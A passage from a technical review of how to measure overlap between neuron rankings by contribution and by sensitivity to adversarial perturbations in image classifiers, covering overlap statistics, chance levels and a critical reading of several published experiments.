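| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

With three of the methods, a trained classifier's list overlapped about as much with an untrained classifier's list as with another trained classifier's. Overlap far above chance therefore doesn't necessarily come from what a classifier learned in training for its task. Repeating a comparison of neuron rankings in an untrained network would be an easy way to check whether it does.

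Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced, gives more weight to the top of the lists. If $m_d$ is the number of items that the two top-$d$ sets share,

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-\theta)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}\theta^{\,d-1}\,\frac{m_d}{d}$$

The measure summarizes the overlap curve in one number, a weighted average of the shares in common at every depth. The parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights decline. Corsi and Urbano used 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, which correspond to looking at about 5, 10 and 20 items.

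For the two word lists, the shares at depths one to five are 0, 0, 2/3, 1 and 1. If the share stays at 1 at greater depths, rank-biased overlap is 0.60 with $\theta=0.8$ and 0.78 with $\theta=0.9$. Rank-biased overlap is not corrected for chance, so two unrelated complete rankings of a large layer's neurons score about $1/((1-\theta)n)$, which is 0.04 for $n=512$ neurons and $\theta=0.95$.

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, point out that a measure based only on set overlap would rate a top-10 list and its reverse as very close. They adapt Kendall's distance, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. An item missing from a list counts as ranking below everything on it. If one list contains both items of a pair and the other contains neither, the other list gives no order for them, and the neutral choice is to count half a disagreement.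 With that choice, two lists of $k$ items with nothing in common have the largest possible distance, $k(3k-1)/2$.

In the six-neuron example, the most sensitive neurons are, in order, 6, 5 and 4, and the top contributors to B on the perturbed input are 5, 4 and 3. The distance between the two lists is 3 out of a possible 12. All three disagreements involve neuron 6, which ranks first for sensitivity but is not among the top three contributors. Zhang and colleagues also used an order-dependent measure based on the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another.

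Spearman's correlation avoids the cut-off altogether by comparing every neuron's two ranks. If $D_i$ is the difference between neuron $i$'s ranks, and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's correlation gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top, which is a serious drawback when most neurons are inactive. If contributions are ranked by absolute value in the layer with 100 active and 412 inactive neurons, the inactive neurons tie for last place on both measures. Spearman's correlation is then about 0.98 even if the two rankings of the active neurons are unrelated. It should therefore cover active neurons only.

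The next table shows the value of each measure for the same pair of rankings in the six-neuron example. The last column gives the average value for unrelated rankings of six neurons.

| Measure | Example | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons in common, top three | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard similarity, top three | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Kuncheva's index, top three | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap, top three, $\theta=0.8$ | 0.51 | 0.41 |
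| 1 − Kendall distance ÷ maximum, top three | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Spearman's correlation, all six | 0.09 | 0 |

The values range from 0.09 to 0.75 on the same data, so someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can make the agreement look weak or strong.

### The size and sign of the scores

None of these measures uses the neurons' scores. Suppose the top three contributors add 5.0, 0.2 and 0.1 to a logit, and the sensitive set also has three neurons. If the two sets share only the second and third contributors, their Jaccard similarity is 0.5, but the shared neurons supply 6% of the top three's total contribution. If they share only the first, the similarity is 0.2, but the shared neuron supplies 94%. Reporting this percentage next to the similarity takes one extra line.

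Jaccard similarity can also hide differences in sign. In a two-class classifier, the neurons with the largest absolute contributions to the margin of A over B also have the largest absolute contributions to the margin of B over A. The two sets have a similarity of 1 even though every contribution has the opposite sign. When one of the scores is sensitivity, the analyst can separate the neurons whose activations rose from those whose activations fell and compare each group with the contributors.

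### Redundant neurons

Networks often have several neurons that carry nearly the same signal. Suppose we replace neuron 5 in the example with four copies, each with the same activation and readout weights a quarter as large. The classifier's outputs stay the same. Each copy keeps the sensitivity of 1.4, but its contribution to B on the perturbed input is 0.45 instead of 1.80.

The three most sensitive neurons are now neuron 6 and two of the copies, and the top three contributors are neuron 4 and two of the copies. The Jaccard similarity was 0.5 before the split and is now 0.5, 0.2 or 0, depending on which of the tied copies are in each top three.

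Some measures take near matches into account. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) lists one that accounts for correlations between the selected features, and *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares several. The second paper calculated each measure for all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features. The adjusted measures gave very different results from the unadjusted one. One adjusted measure often gave higher values than the others because it could match several features in one set to the same feature in the other. Applied to neurons, such a measure could count four sensitive copies as four matches for a single contributor. The adjusted measure without a correction for chance also differed strongly from the rest, so that correction is still needed when a measure allows for redundancy.

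### Sampling noise

Both scores are averages over a limited number of images, so another sample would give somewhat different sets. Even two measures with identical true rankings would therefore have a similarity below 1. Kuncheva saw the effect of noise in a spam-filtering dataset with 57 features, where ten runs of feature selection agreed more with one another when each estimate of a feature set's quality was an average of 100 evaluations instead of 10.

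Splitting the images at random into two halves shows how much overlap is attainable. Let $q_i$ be the probability that neuron $i$ is in the top-$k$ contribution set from one half, and $s_i$ the probability that it is in the top-$k$ sensitivity set. Treating the halves as independent samples, the contribution set from one half and the sensitivity set from the other share $\sum_i q_i s_i$ neurons on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

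$$\sum_i q_i s_i\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2\;\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The first sum on the right is the average number of neurons that the two halves' contribution sets share, and the second is the corresponding average for their sensitivity sets. An analyst can estimate both by repeating the split many times.

If the contribution sets share 16 of 20 neurons and the sensitivity sets share 18, the cap on overlap is $\sqrt{16\times18}$, or about 17 neurons, which is a Jaccard similarity of 0.74. An observed overlap of 15 neurons would then be close to the maximum for this sample, even though its Jaccard similarity is only 0.60.

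The cap applies to sets computed from different halves of the images. The overlap between two sets computed from the same images can exceed it, because a few unusual images may raise the same neurons in both rankings. Scores from half the images are also noisier than scores from all of them, so the cap is somewhat too low for rankings based on the full sample.

Nogueira and colleagues recommend measuring the stability of a single method by drawing bootstrap samples from the data with replacement, repeating the selection on each and comparing the resulting sets. They also derive confidence intervals for the stability estimate.

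### Overlap between six neuron-ranking methods

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) applies plain overlap and a rank-weighted vote to six methods of finding neurons in language models. Each method ranks the 768 neurons of a layer by how closely they are tied to a concept, such as a part of speech. Some methods compare activations on words that do and don't fit the concept, while others train a probe and use its weights to rank the neurons. None of them measures contribution or sensitivity, but comparing their rankings poses the same statistical problem.

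Their plain measure is a method's average Jaccard similarity with the other methods. Their voting measure works like Zhang and colleagues' vote across images, except that the votes come from methods. The neurons with the most votes form a consensus set, and a method's score is the Jaccard similarity between its own set and the consensus set. The order of the neurons therefore affects which ones enter the consensus set but not the final comparison.

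The table gives average scores for BERT, a language model, over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in three layers.

| Method | Average overlap | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless (difference in mean activation) | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Probe with mixed penalty | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Probe with lasso penalty | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Probe with ridge penalty | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU (overlap of high activations with the concept) | 0.156 | 0.365 |
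| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The chance formula gives an average of 0.020 for these set sizes, which matches the random row. Even the Gaussian probe's score of 0.086 is about four times that. The two measures put the methods in almost the same order, so using rank information changed little here apart from the scale. The vote scores are about twice as high, probably because a consensus set favours neurons that several methods have in common.

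Fan and colleagues also report that particular pairs of methods overlap by up to 66%. Their formula gives only the intersection, which suggests that these figures are shares of the set. But their random baseline of less than 3% fits Jaccard similarity better, because unrelated sets of these sizes would share 3.9% of their members on average. If 66% is a share, the Jaccard similarity is 0.49.

For two of the probes, agreement with the consensus fell in the last layer. In BERT, the mixed-penalty probe's score dropped from 0.544 in layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12. Fan and colleagues attribute such difficulties to highly correlated neurons in the last layers, a problem that could also affect comparisons in the penultimate layer of an image classifier. They also acknowledge that a group of similar methods could dominate the vote and give a different but valid method a low score.

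### What to report with an overlap

A report of overlap needs at least the value of $k$ and the numbers of shared neurons, active neurons and total neurons in the layer. Readers can then calculate the chance level and any set-based measure. For example, a report might state: "The two top-20 sets share 15 neurons (Jaccard similarity 0.60). Of the layer's 512 neurons, 100 are active, so unrelated rankings would share 4 on average. Sampling noise limits the expected overlap to about 17."

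Readers also need to know whether contribution refers to a logit or a margin, which images each score comes from, whether the ranking keeps the sign, and how ties were broken. An overlap curve should accompany any single choice of $k$. If each target class has its own pair of sets, the results should also include the value for each class, because an average of 0.6 could come from ten classes near 0.6 or from six with identical sets and four with no neurons in common.

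## What experiments on classifiers have found

Only one group appears to have compared contribution and sensitivity directly, neuron by neuron, in a trained classifier. Zhang and colleagues first did so in November 2019 using Jaccard similarity, then switched to two rank-based measures for a longer version published in a journal in 2021. Other researchers have tested related questions, such as whether attacks weaken the neurons that support the right answer, and whether the filters behind a network's accuracy are also the ones that attacks exploit.

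### The top 20 neurons of VGG-16

The 2019 comparison covers the last pooling layer of VGG-16, which has 512 channels. For each CIFAR-10 class, Zhang and colleagues took images of the other nine classes and attacked them with PGD aimed at the chosen class. Using only the images on which the attack succeeded, they ranked the neurons by contribution and by perturbation, then compared the two top-20 sets.

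They plotted the results and described the overlap as "very high", but gave no chance level. The chance level for 20 neurons out of 512 is only about 0.02, so a very high overlap would rule out coincidence unless most of the layer is inactive. A chance level is more useful when the overlap is small. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares the sets of neurons that help to detect text from different language models. The average Jaccard similarity between these sets is 0.073, which is small but about 24 times what random sets would give.

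The method favours overlap in two ways. Both scores include the same change in activation, and Zhang and colleagues kept only successful attacks. An attack succeeds when the target's logit ends up highest, so in the images they kept, neurons with large readout weights to the target became active. This selection probably made little difference in an unprotected network, where PGD rarely fails, but it would matter much more in an adversarially trained one.

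### Levenshtein similarity and its floor

The journal version adds a ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. For CIFAR-10, it reports Levenshtein similarities from 0.46 to 0.72 (mean 0.554) and Spearman correlations from 0.36 to 0.53 (mean 0.428). Both sets of figures need further analysis before they can be interpreted.

The edits that Levenshtein distance counts are insertions, deletions and substitutions. For two lists of length $k$, the printed similarity formula amounts to

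$$L=1-\frac{\mathrm{lev}}{2k}$$

Two lists with nothing in common need $k$ substitutions, so they score 0.5. No two lists of equal length can score lower, because $k$ substitutions are always enough. The reported minimum of 0.46 is therefore impossible under this formula.

The likely explanation is that the software charged 2 for a substitution, the same as for a deletion plus an insertion. Some common software does this by default. The distance is then $2k-2\ell$, where $\ell$ is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the largest group of neurons that appear in both lists in the same order. The similarity becomes

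$$L=\frac{\ell}{k}$$

and two lists with nothing in common score 0.

The two formulas give very different pictures. Under the printed one, a mean of 0.554 would mean that it takes about 18 edits to turn one list of 20 into the other, hardly fewer than for lists with nothing in common. If substitutions cost 2, about 11 of the 20 neurons appear in both lists in the same order. Every one of those neurons belongs to both sets, so the average Jaccard similarity would be at least

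$$\frac{0.554}{2-0.554}\approx 0.38$$

By the same calculation, the overlap would be at least 0.30 for the lowest value and 0.56 for the highest. This is substantial, though "very high" may overstate it.

The scores of 0.46 and 0.72 are also odd for lists of 20 neurons. When substitutions count as 2, a pair of lists that long can only score a multiple of 0.05. Lists of 50 would fit, since 23/50 is 0.46 and 36/50 is 0.72. Fifty is also about 10% of the layer, a cut-off that Zhang and colleagues use elsewhere. The lower bound on Jaccard similarity is the same for either length, but unrelated lists would score at most about 0.04 on average with 20 neurons and 0.10 with 50.

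### What a Spearman correlation of 0.43 could mean

The mean correlation of 0.428 compares a signed ranking with an unsigned one, so it may not indicate moderate agreement. Zhang and colleagues ranked all the neurons in the layer by signed contribution, which puts a neuron with a large negative contribution last even though it may rank first for sensitivity.

Suppose that the size of a neuron's contribution ranks the neurons in exactly the same order as sensitivity does. Suppose also that every neuron is active and that a fraction $f$ of them, spread evenly through the ranking, have positive readout weights to the target. In a large layer the correlation is then

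$$\rho=2f-1$$

With half the weights positive, perfect agreement in size gives a correlation of zero. With 71% positive, it gives 0.43.

Inactive neurons can produce the same correlation of 0.43 even when the two scores are unrelated among the active neurons. This happens, for example, in a layer of 512 neurons where 412 are inactive, 72 of the other 100 have positive readout weights, and tied neurons get their average rank.

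The Levenshtein results help distinguish between these cases. In the layer with 100 active neurons and unrelated scores, two lists of 20 would share about four neurons, and two lists of 50 would share about 25. The average similarity could therefore not exceed 0.2 for lists of 20 or 0.5 for lists of 50, and the reported mean is above both. If a substitution counted as two edits, the agreement at the top of the rankings is probably real. A table with the number of active neurons and the signs of their readout weights would settle which case applies.

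### Sensitive neurons for different targets

Zhang and colleagues listed the most sensitive 10% of neurons in several layers for each target class, to see whether the attack's target affects which neurons are sensitive. The table compares the lists for the first two classes, airplane and automobile.

| Layer | Channels | Length of each list | Shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
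| conv7 | 256 | 25 | 21 | 2.4 | 0.72 |
| conv11 | 512 | 50 | 49 | 4.9 | 0.96 |
| conv13 | 512 | 50 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.11 |

For this pair, the lists diverge very late. They are almost identical two layers before the end of the convolutional part, but in the last layer they share only about twice as many neurons as expected by chance.

In conv11, then, a neuron's sensitivity hardly depends on the attack's target class. The same neurons change with either of the two targets, perhaps because they have large activations or respond to fine detail that any attack disturbs.

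The result for conv13 matters more for the main comparison, because its output feeds the pooling layer where Zhang and colleagues compared the two rankings. A neuron's scale and its activation on a given clean image are the same for both targets, so if either determined which neurons were most sensitive, the two lists would be nearly the same. The attack's target evidently has a large effect, as it should if the attack's direction depends on the readout weights. But this is only one pair of classes, and a more similar-looking pair, such as cat and dog, could share more neurons.

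### Suppressing the sensitive neurons

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the sensitive neurons cause the errors, since overlap alone doesn't show this. They multiplied the activations of the most sensitive 10% of neurons by a factor below 1, which is gentler than ablation. Robustness was best at a factor near 0.85 and collapsed near 0.7.

The six-neuron example shows why suppression can help and why it has a limit. On the perturbed input, the three most sensitive neurons together contribute 3.87 to the margin of B over A, and the others contribute −2.78. With a suppression factor $s$, the margin is

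$$3.87\,s-2.78$$

which falls below zero once $s$ is less than about 0.72. A factor of 0.7 therefore restores the correct prediction, A. But a clean photograph of class B could produce exactly the same activations, and the same suppression would make the classifier call it A. The last layer sees only activations, so it can't tell the two inputs apart.

Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training to make the sensitive neurons more stable. It penalized activation changes in the most sensitive 10% of neurons in layers conv8 to conv13. For comparison, they also applied the penalty to all neurons and to a random 10%. The table shows the accuracy (%) of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. C&W is an attack that uses optimization to search for a small perturbation.

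| Neurons stabilized | Clean images | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 85.1 | 37.4 | 13.4 |
| Random 10% | 83.5 | 35.5 | 13.8 |
| All | 85.2 | 37.9 | 14.3 |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0 | 39.6 | 15.3 |

The choice of neurons changes the result under PGD by about four percentage points, well above the 0.3-point variation between three runs with random neurons. The gain over adversarial training alone is smaller, at 2.2 points. Updating the list of sensitive neurons during training made almost no difference.

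Zhang and colleagues did not stabilize the 10% of neurons that contribute most, so their experiment can't show whether choosing neurons by sensitivity works better than choosing them by contribution.

A result on fog doesn't fit the idea that sensitive neurons make a network fragile. In the 2019 version, the adversarially trained network had more sensitive neurons than the ordinary one in most layers on foggy images, yet its reported accuracy was higher (55.64% against 33.64%). Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite this result as further confirmation that sensitivity indicates how robust a network is. They may have swapped the two accuracies.

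### Contribution measured on clean images

In *Fight Perturbations with Perturbations*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) measured contribution on clean images instead, which removes the activation change that the two scores share in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Their "neuron influence" is a neuron's activation times the gradient of the predicted class's confidence. They ranked the 512 neurons in a late layer of a VGG19 by influence and compared the neurons' influence on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images with their influence on attacked versions. Under all four attacks they plotted, the most influential neurons lost some influence, the least influential gained some, and those in between changed little.

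Part of this pattern may arise because influence is measured for the predicted class, which a successful attack changes. In the six-neuron example, neuron 5 contributes −0.05 to A on the clean input, and −0.75 to A but 1.80 to B on the perturbed input. Its contribution to A falls, but its contribution to the predicted class rises from −0.05 to 1.80 because the prediction changes from A to B. The rise at the bottom of the ranking probably reflects this change of class.

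The loss at the top is more informative. It agrees with Kulkarni and Weng's finding that successful attacks lower the activations of neurons important to the correct class. That finding concerns only activations, so a change of class can't produce it.

Chen and Jin's group used the pattern to build a defence called NIP, which adds a perturbation to the input to strengthen the neurons with the most influence on clean images and weaken those with the least. On MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, strengthening only the top neurons corrected 88% of PGD examples, and weakening only the bottom ones corrected more than 90%. Doing both, with five neurons of each kind, corrected nearly all of them. The signed top-20 list that Zhang and colleagues used can't show influential neurons losing activation, because those neurons drop down the ranking of contributors to the wrong class.

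They also ran what seems to be the closest thing to an independent check of the overlap. They took the five most influential and five least influential neurons on 100 clean images. They then chose the ten most sensitive neurons on 100 PGD examples, using their own implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method, and ten more with a defence called channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS). They report that more than 60% of the neurons chosen by influence overlapped with those chosen by the other two methods.

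If the influence-based and sensitive sets of ten neurons share six, their Jaccard similarity is 0.43. Two random sets of ten would share on average about 0.2 neurons in the VGG19 layer and 0.1 in the 1,024-neuron MobileNetV1 layer. The overlap is therefore far above chance, even though contribution and sensitivity are computed from different images. Taking neurons from both ends of the ranking probably increases the overlap, since sensitivity ignores sign.

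The overlap that Chen and colleagues report is weaker evidence than it looks. They give it as a rough average, without a separate figure for sensitivity. Their PGD settings also allow a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255, and a perturbation that large could affect different neurons than a smaller one would.

### Readout weights and activations under attack

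Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, provide direct evidence on whether readout weights influence an attack. They sorted the 512 penultimate-layer neurons of a ResNet-18 by readout weight to an image's true class, then plotted average activations for clean CIFAR-10 images and PGD examples.

In an ordinarily trained network, clean images mostly activated neurons with positive weights to the true class, while attacked images tended to activate neurons with negative weights. The linear approximation predicts this pattern. The network's accuracy under the attack was 0%.

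Adversarial training brought the two activation patterns closer together and raised accuracy under attack to 46.6%. But among the neurons ranked from about 350th to 512th, which all had negative weights, roughly 150 were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones. These neurons would score high on sensitivity and low on contribution to the true class.

The average also hides large differences between classes. The robust network classified 69.0% of attacked automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of attacked cats. For automobiles, the most active neurons were generally those with the largest readout weights. For cats, the most active neurons ranked between about 26th and 125th by weight. Yan and colleagues suggest that this mismatch makes a class less robust. Another possibility is that cats share features with dogs and other animals, so the neurons most active on cats can't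 have large weights for "cat" alone.

To test their explanation, they trained networks that rescale each neuron according to its relevance. The correct class is unknown at test time, so a small auxiliary classifier first makes a provisional prediction. The network then calculates each neuron's effect on the auxiliary classifier's two top-scoring classes and scales down the neurons with a negative effect. Nearly switching off these negative neurons raised accuracy under PGD attack from 46.64% to 49.87%. Also scaling the positive neurons by their relevance raised it to as much as 51.23%, and accuracy on cats rose from 16.7% to 22.3%.

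The modified network was still more accurate than the unmodified one under a stronger attack that also targeted the provisional predictions (48.70% against 44.72%). With CAS, the older method that Chen and Jin's group used in their overlap test, accuracy fell to 43.22%, below that of the unmodified network. An intervention on neurons can therefore seem to help until it is tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

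Yan and colleagues did not rank neurons by sensitivity, so they did not measure how much the top contributors overlap with the most sensitive neurons. Their work suggests that the overlap would depend on the class and on how the network was trained. In the networks with the strongest rescaling, most neurons were nearly inactive, so the two groups might coincide only because so few active neurons remained to choose from.

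### Filters behind accuracy and filters behind attacks

Ghorbani and Zou asked whether the filters that make a network accurate are also those that make it vulnerable. They attacked Inception-v3 with PGD, each time aiming at a random wrong class, and calculated a second set of Shapley values for its filters. This time the performance measure was

$$V=\text{attack success rate}-\text{accuracy on clean images}$$

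A filter scores high if it helps the attack without helping accuracy much. The rank correlation between these scores and the filters' scores for accuracy was only 0.3. Ghorbani and Zou took this as a sign that the filters interact differently on attacked images.

The correlation understates the relationship, because $V$ already subtracts accuracy. Shapley values are additive, so each filter's vulnerability score is its value for attack success minus its value for accuracy. For the correlation to be positive despite this subtraction, the values for attack success and accuracy must be more strongly related. For example, if the accuracy values vary half as much as the success values, and we treat 0.3 as an ordinary correlation, the correlation between the success and accuracy values is about 0.72.

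Subtracting accuracy makes more sense for repair, which aims to find filters the network can do without. Removing the 16 filters with the highest vulnerability scores cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 74% to 67%. When Ghorbani and Zou chose filters by conductance, they had to remove 20 to weaken the attack as much, and clean accuracy fell to 53.2%. By contrast, removing the ten filters most important for accuracy had cut clean accuracy to 38%. The vulnerability and accuracy lists clearly differ at the top, even if the underlying values are related.

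The repair did not make the network robust. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new attack designed for the modified network still worked. Attacks made on other architectures became less successful, by 37% on average. The 16 filters were necessary for one set of adversarial images, but an attacker who knows they are gone can use other filters. This makes it hard to speak of a network's "vulnerable neurons" without naming the attack.

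The vulnerability score measures how much a filter helps an attack, which is a kind of contribution. A filter could react strongly to the attack and still have a score of zero.

### Vision transformers and adversarially trained networks

No work published up to late 2026 appears to repeat Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a vision transformer or an adversarially trained network. The direct evidence therefore comes from two convolutional networks with standard training, attacked with targeted PGD. Several newer papers measure overlap in other architectures, but they compare different quantities.

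*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) ranks a transformer's neurons by activation times gradient on clean and attacked images. It then measures the proportion of top neurons on attacked images that were not in the top set on clean ones. This proportion is low in the first three layers and reaches 30–40% in the middle layers, for sets of at least 1% of the neurons. The middle-layer figures correspond to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.43 to 0.54 between the clean and attacked sets.

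The proportion of new neurons drops sharply in the last one or two layers. Zhang and colleagues' lists for different targets might suggest the opposite, since the neurons near the output of VGG-16 depended most on the attack's aim. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhang and colleagues compared sensitivity between two targets, while the proportion of new neurons is based on contribution before and after an attack. Transformers may also differ from convolutional networks here.

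*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* also uses Jaccard similarity to compare the sets of features active in a transformer on clean images, attacked images, and images containing random noise. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features. The sets show which features are active on an image, but not how much each one adds to a class score.

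*Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares the paths through a network that are active for pairs of images from two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Attacks increased the overlap between the paths of different classes, which fits the idea that attacks activate neurons belonging to the other class. Adversarial training limited this increase. It also reduced the overlap between images of the same class, so the trained network used more varied paths. If an adversarially trained network's top contributors also vary more from image to image, one top-20 list per class would describe it less well than it would an ordinary network.

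## What agreement would show about the mechanism

Zhang and colleagues take the overlap as evidence that sensitive neurons play a critical part in a network's mistakes under attack. Spelled out, the reasoning needs three premises:

1. The two sets share more neurons than unrelated rankings would.
2. The excess doesn't come from the activation change that both scores include, or from differences in activation scale.
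3. A neuron's scores reflect how much it affects the output.

Agreement between the two measures would support the conclusion that perturbations change the classifier's decision through the same neurons that normally carry evidence about the class. If that is right, the network has no separate group of vulnerable neurons that could be removed with little loss of accuracy, and making it robust means changing the evidence it relies on.

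### More overlap than chance

This is the safest premise, but the evidence for it is incomplete because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the layer's 512 neurons were active. By our reading of their Levenshtein scores, two lists of 20 have about 11 neurons in common. Unrelated rankings would share that many on average only if about 36 neurons were active, because 20 × 20 / 36 is about 11. For lists of 50, the same calculation gives about 90 active neurons.

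If two sets of ten neurons share six, chance would explain the overlap only in a layer with about 17 active neurons. A layer that only has to separate ten classes could conceivably have so few, but the overlap that Chen and colleagues reported in other networks makes this less likely as a general explanation.

### Shared images and activation scale

The shared activation change and differences in scale could each produce some overlap even if the attack were unrelated to the class scores.

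Scale probably doesn't explain all of the overlap, because Chen and colleagues found overlap with clean images, and the sensitive neurons near VGG-16's output depend on the attack's target. But scale could still explain part of it, and nobody appears to have run the matched permutation test that would measure how much.

An attack moves a neuron partly because the neuron's readout weights make the move useful to the attacker. This causal connection between contribution and sensitivity is the conclusion being tested, so the comparison should preserve it. Matching neurons on readout weights as well as activation scale would remove the connection along with the artifact of scale.

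### Whether the scores track causal effects

In the penultimate layer, contribution satisfies the third premise because removing a neuron lowers the logit by exactly that neuron's contribution. Sensitivity does not satisfy this premise, as neuron 6 in the six-neuron example shows.

In earlier layers, either score may not reflect a neuron's effect, because neurons interact. Ghorbani and Zou describe two neurons that improve performance if both are present or both absent, and harm it if only one is present. Ablating just one makes it look vital, even though the network works without the pair. With the saturated pair described earlier, ablating just one makes it look unimportant, even though the network needs the pair.

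Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested seven neuron-ranking methods against the effects of removing the neurons. Each neuron was a row of a weight matrix, which computes one output of a layer. The results are only indirect evidence about image classifiers, because the study used language models and none of the seven methods measures sensitivity to a perturbation.

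For each ranking, they set the lowest-ranked 30% of rows to zero and measured the model's perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Removing these rows should do little damage if the ranking is good. They also computed each ranking from 8 text samples and again from 128, then compared the two sets of lowest-ranked rows. The table shows five rankings for Llama-3.1-8B. Unrelated sets of this size would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.18.

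| Ranking | Jaccard similarity, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity after removing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size times input size | 0.981 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.934 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.756 | 97.8 |
| Relevance propagation and integrated gradients combined | 0.727 | 66.1 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.635 | 830.4 |

Mean activation ranks the rows almost identically from either sample, yet the rows it ranks lowest are essential. Relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons, is much less stable but does far better, although its perplexity of 830 still means a badly damaged model. Of the three rankings that use attribution, however, relevance propagation was both the least stable and the least accurate, so instability doesn't indicate accuracy either.

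The result for mean activation matters for the classifier comparison because an overlap caused by activation scale would also be reproducible. Getting the same top-20 sets from another sample of images would therefore show only that sampling noise is low.

Eswar and colleagues found that rows on which two methods disagree also carry causal information. They built a ranking from the rows that relevance propagation selected and integrated gradients did not. Removing its lowest rows gave a perplexity of 28.0, compared with 66.1 for the combined ranking, and removing its highest rows did more damage than removing the highest rows of the combined ranking. Removing the rows that both methods placed in the lowest 30% gave a still lower perplexity of 10.7. Both selections are subsets of a full 30% list, so part of the improvement may come from removing fewer rows. Even so, the results give analysts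 a reason not to discard neurons that only one score selects.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that a probe is no substitute for this kind of test, because its accuracy depends as much on the probe as on the neurons. They ranked the 768 neurons of a layer in a multilingual version of BERT by relevance to grammatical attributes, such as tense or number, and gave the top neurons to two kinds of probe. In some cases, one probe did better with a reversed ranking than the other did with a ranking in its original order. Only about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer showed the expected order, in which every ranking beats a random one and every reversed ranking does worse than random.

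Antverg and Belinkov changed the activations of the top-ranked neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. Neurons ranked by the difference in their mean activation between attribute values had the largest effect, although this ranking had not performed best when evaluated with probes. They conclude that the information neurons encode and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same.

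Overlap between rankings has the same limit. For grammatical number, Spanish and French share 70 of their top 100 neurons (a Jaccard similarity of 0.54), against 13 expected by chance. This is good evidence that the model encodes number similarly in both languages, but finding out whether it uses those neurons still requires intervening on them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a simple probe can read every "A and B" combination of the inputs from suitable random networks before any training.

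Sensitivity measures encoding, meaning whether a neuron's activation changes in response to the perturbation. It does not show whether later layers respond to that change.

### Evidence under attack and evidence on clean images

The conclusion is about neurons that normally carry class evidence, but Zhang and colleagues measured contribution on attacked images. Even if all three premises hold, their top contributors might be barely active on ordinary images of the target class.

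An attack may also change what the most sensitive neurons respond to. Zhang and colleagues mapped which parts of an image the most and least sensitive neurons responded to before and after an attack. The most sensitive neurons shifted towards noisy backgrounds and other meaningless regions, while the least sensitive ones hardly changed. The paper shows only three neurons of each kind per network, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

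The last layer receives only activations, so analyzing it can't reveal such a shift. Agreement between the rankings can therefore support the claim that clean and attacked decisions share a route from neurons to class scores, but not that they share one from pixels to neurons.

Zhang and colleagues' suppression experiment bears more directly on the evidence the classifier uses for normal images. Scaling down the most sensitive 10% of neurons quickly ruined accuracy on clean images, whereas scaling down the same number of less sensitive neurons had little effect. This fits the conclusion, but the two groups probably differed in activation scale. Multiplying a large activation by 0.7 removes more signal than multiplying a small one by 0.7, so some of the damage may have come from larger changes in activation.

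### What a low overlap would mean

Low overlap is even weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than high overlap is for a shared one, mainly because neurons can be redundant. Suppose 40 penultimate neurons carry the same signal about the class. Twenty have an activation of 1.0 and a margin weight of 0.3, and the other 20 have an activation of 2.0 and a margin weight of 0.1. An attack then halves the signal.

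| Neurons | Contribution to the margin, clean | Activation change |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | 0.3 each | 0.5 each |
| Other 20 | 0.2 each | 1.0 each |

The first 20 neurons are the top contributors and the other 20 are the most sensitive, so the Jaccard similarity between the two sets is 0. Yet all 40 carry the same evidence, and the attack acts on all of them at once.

Eswar and colleagues found something similar in real language models when they removed rows to make the models refuse harmful requests. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients selected almost entirely different rows. Their top-1% sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06, though this was about ten times the chance level. Removing either set still made the models refuse. On Llama-3.1-8B, both methods raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to 82–95%.

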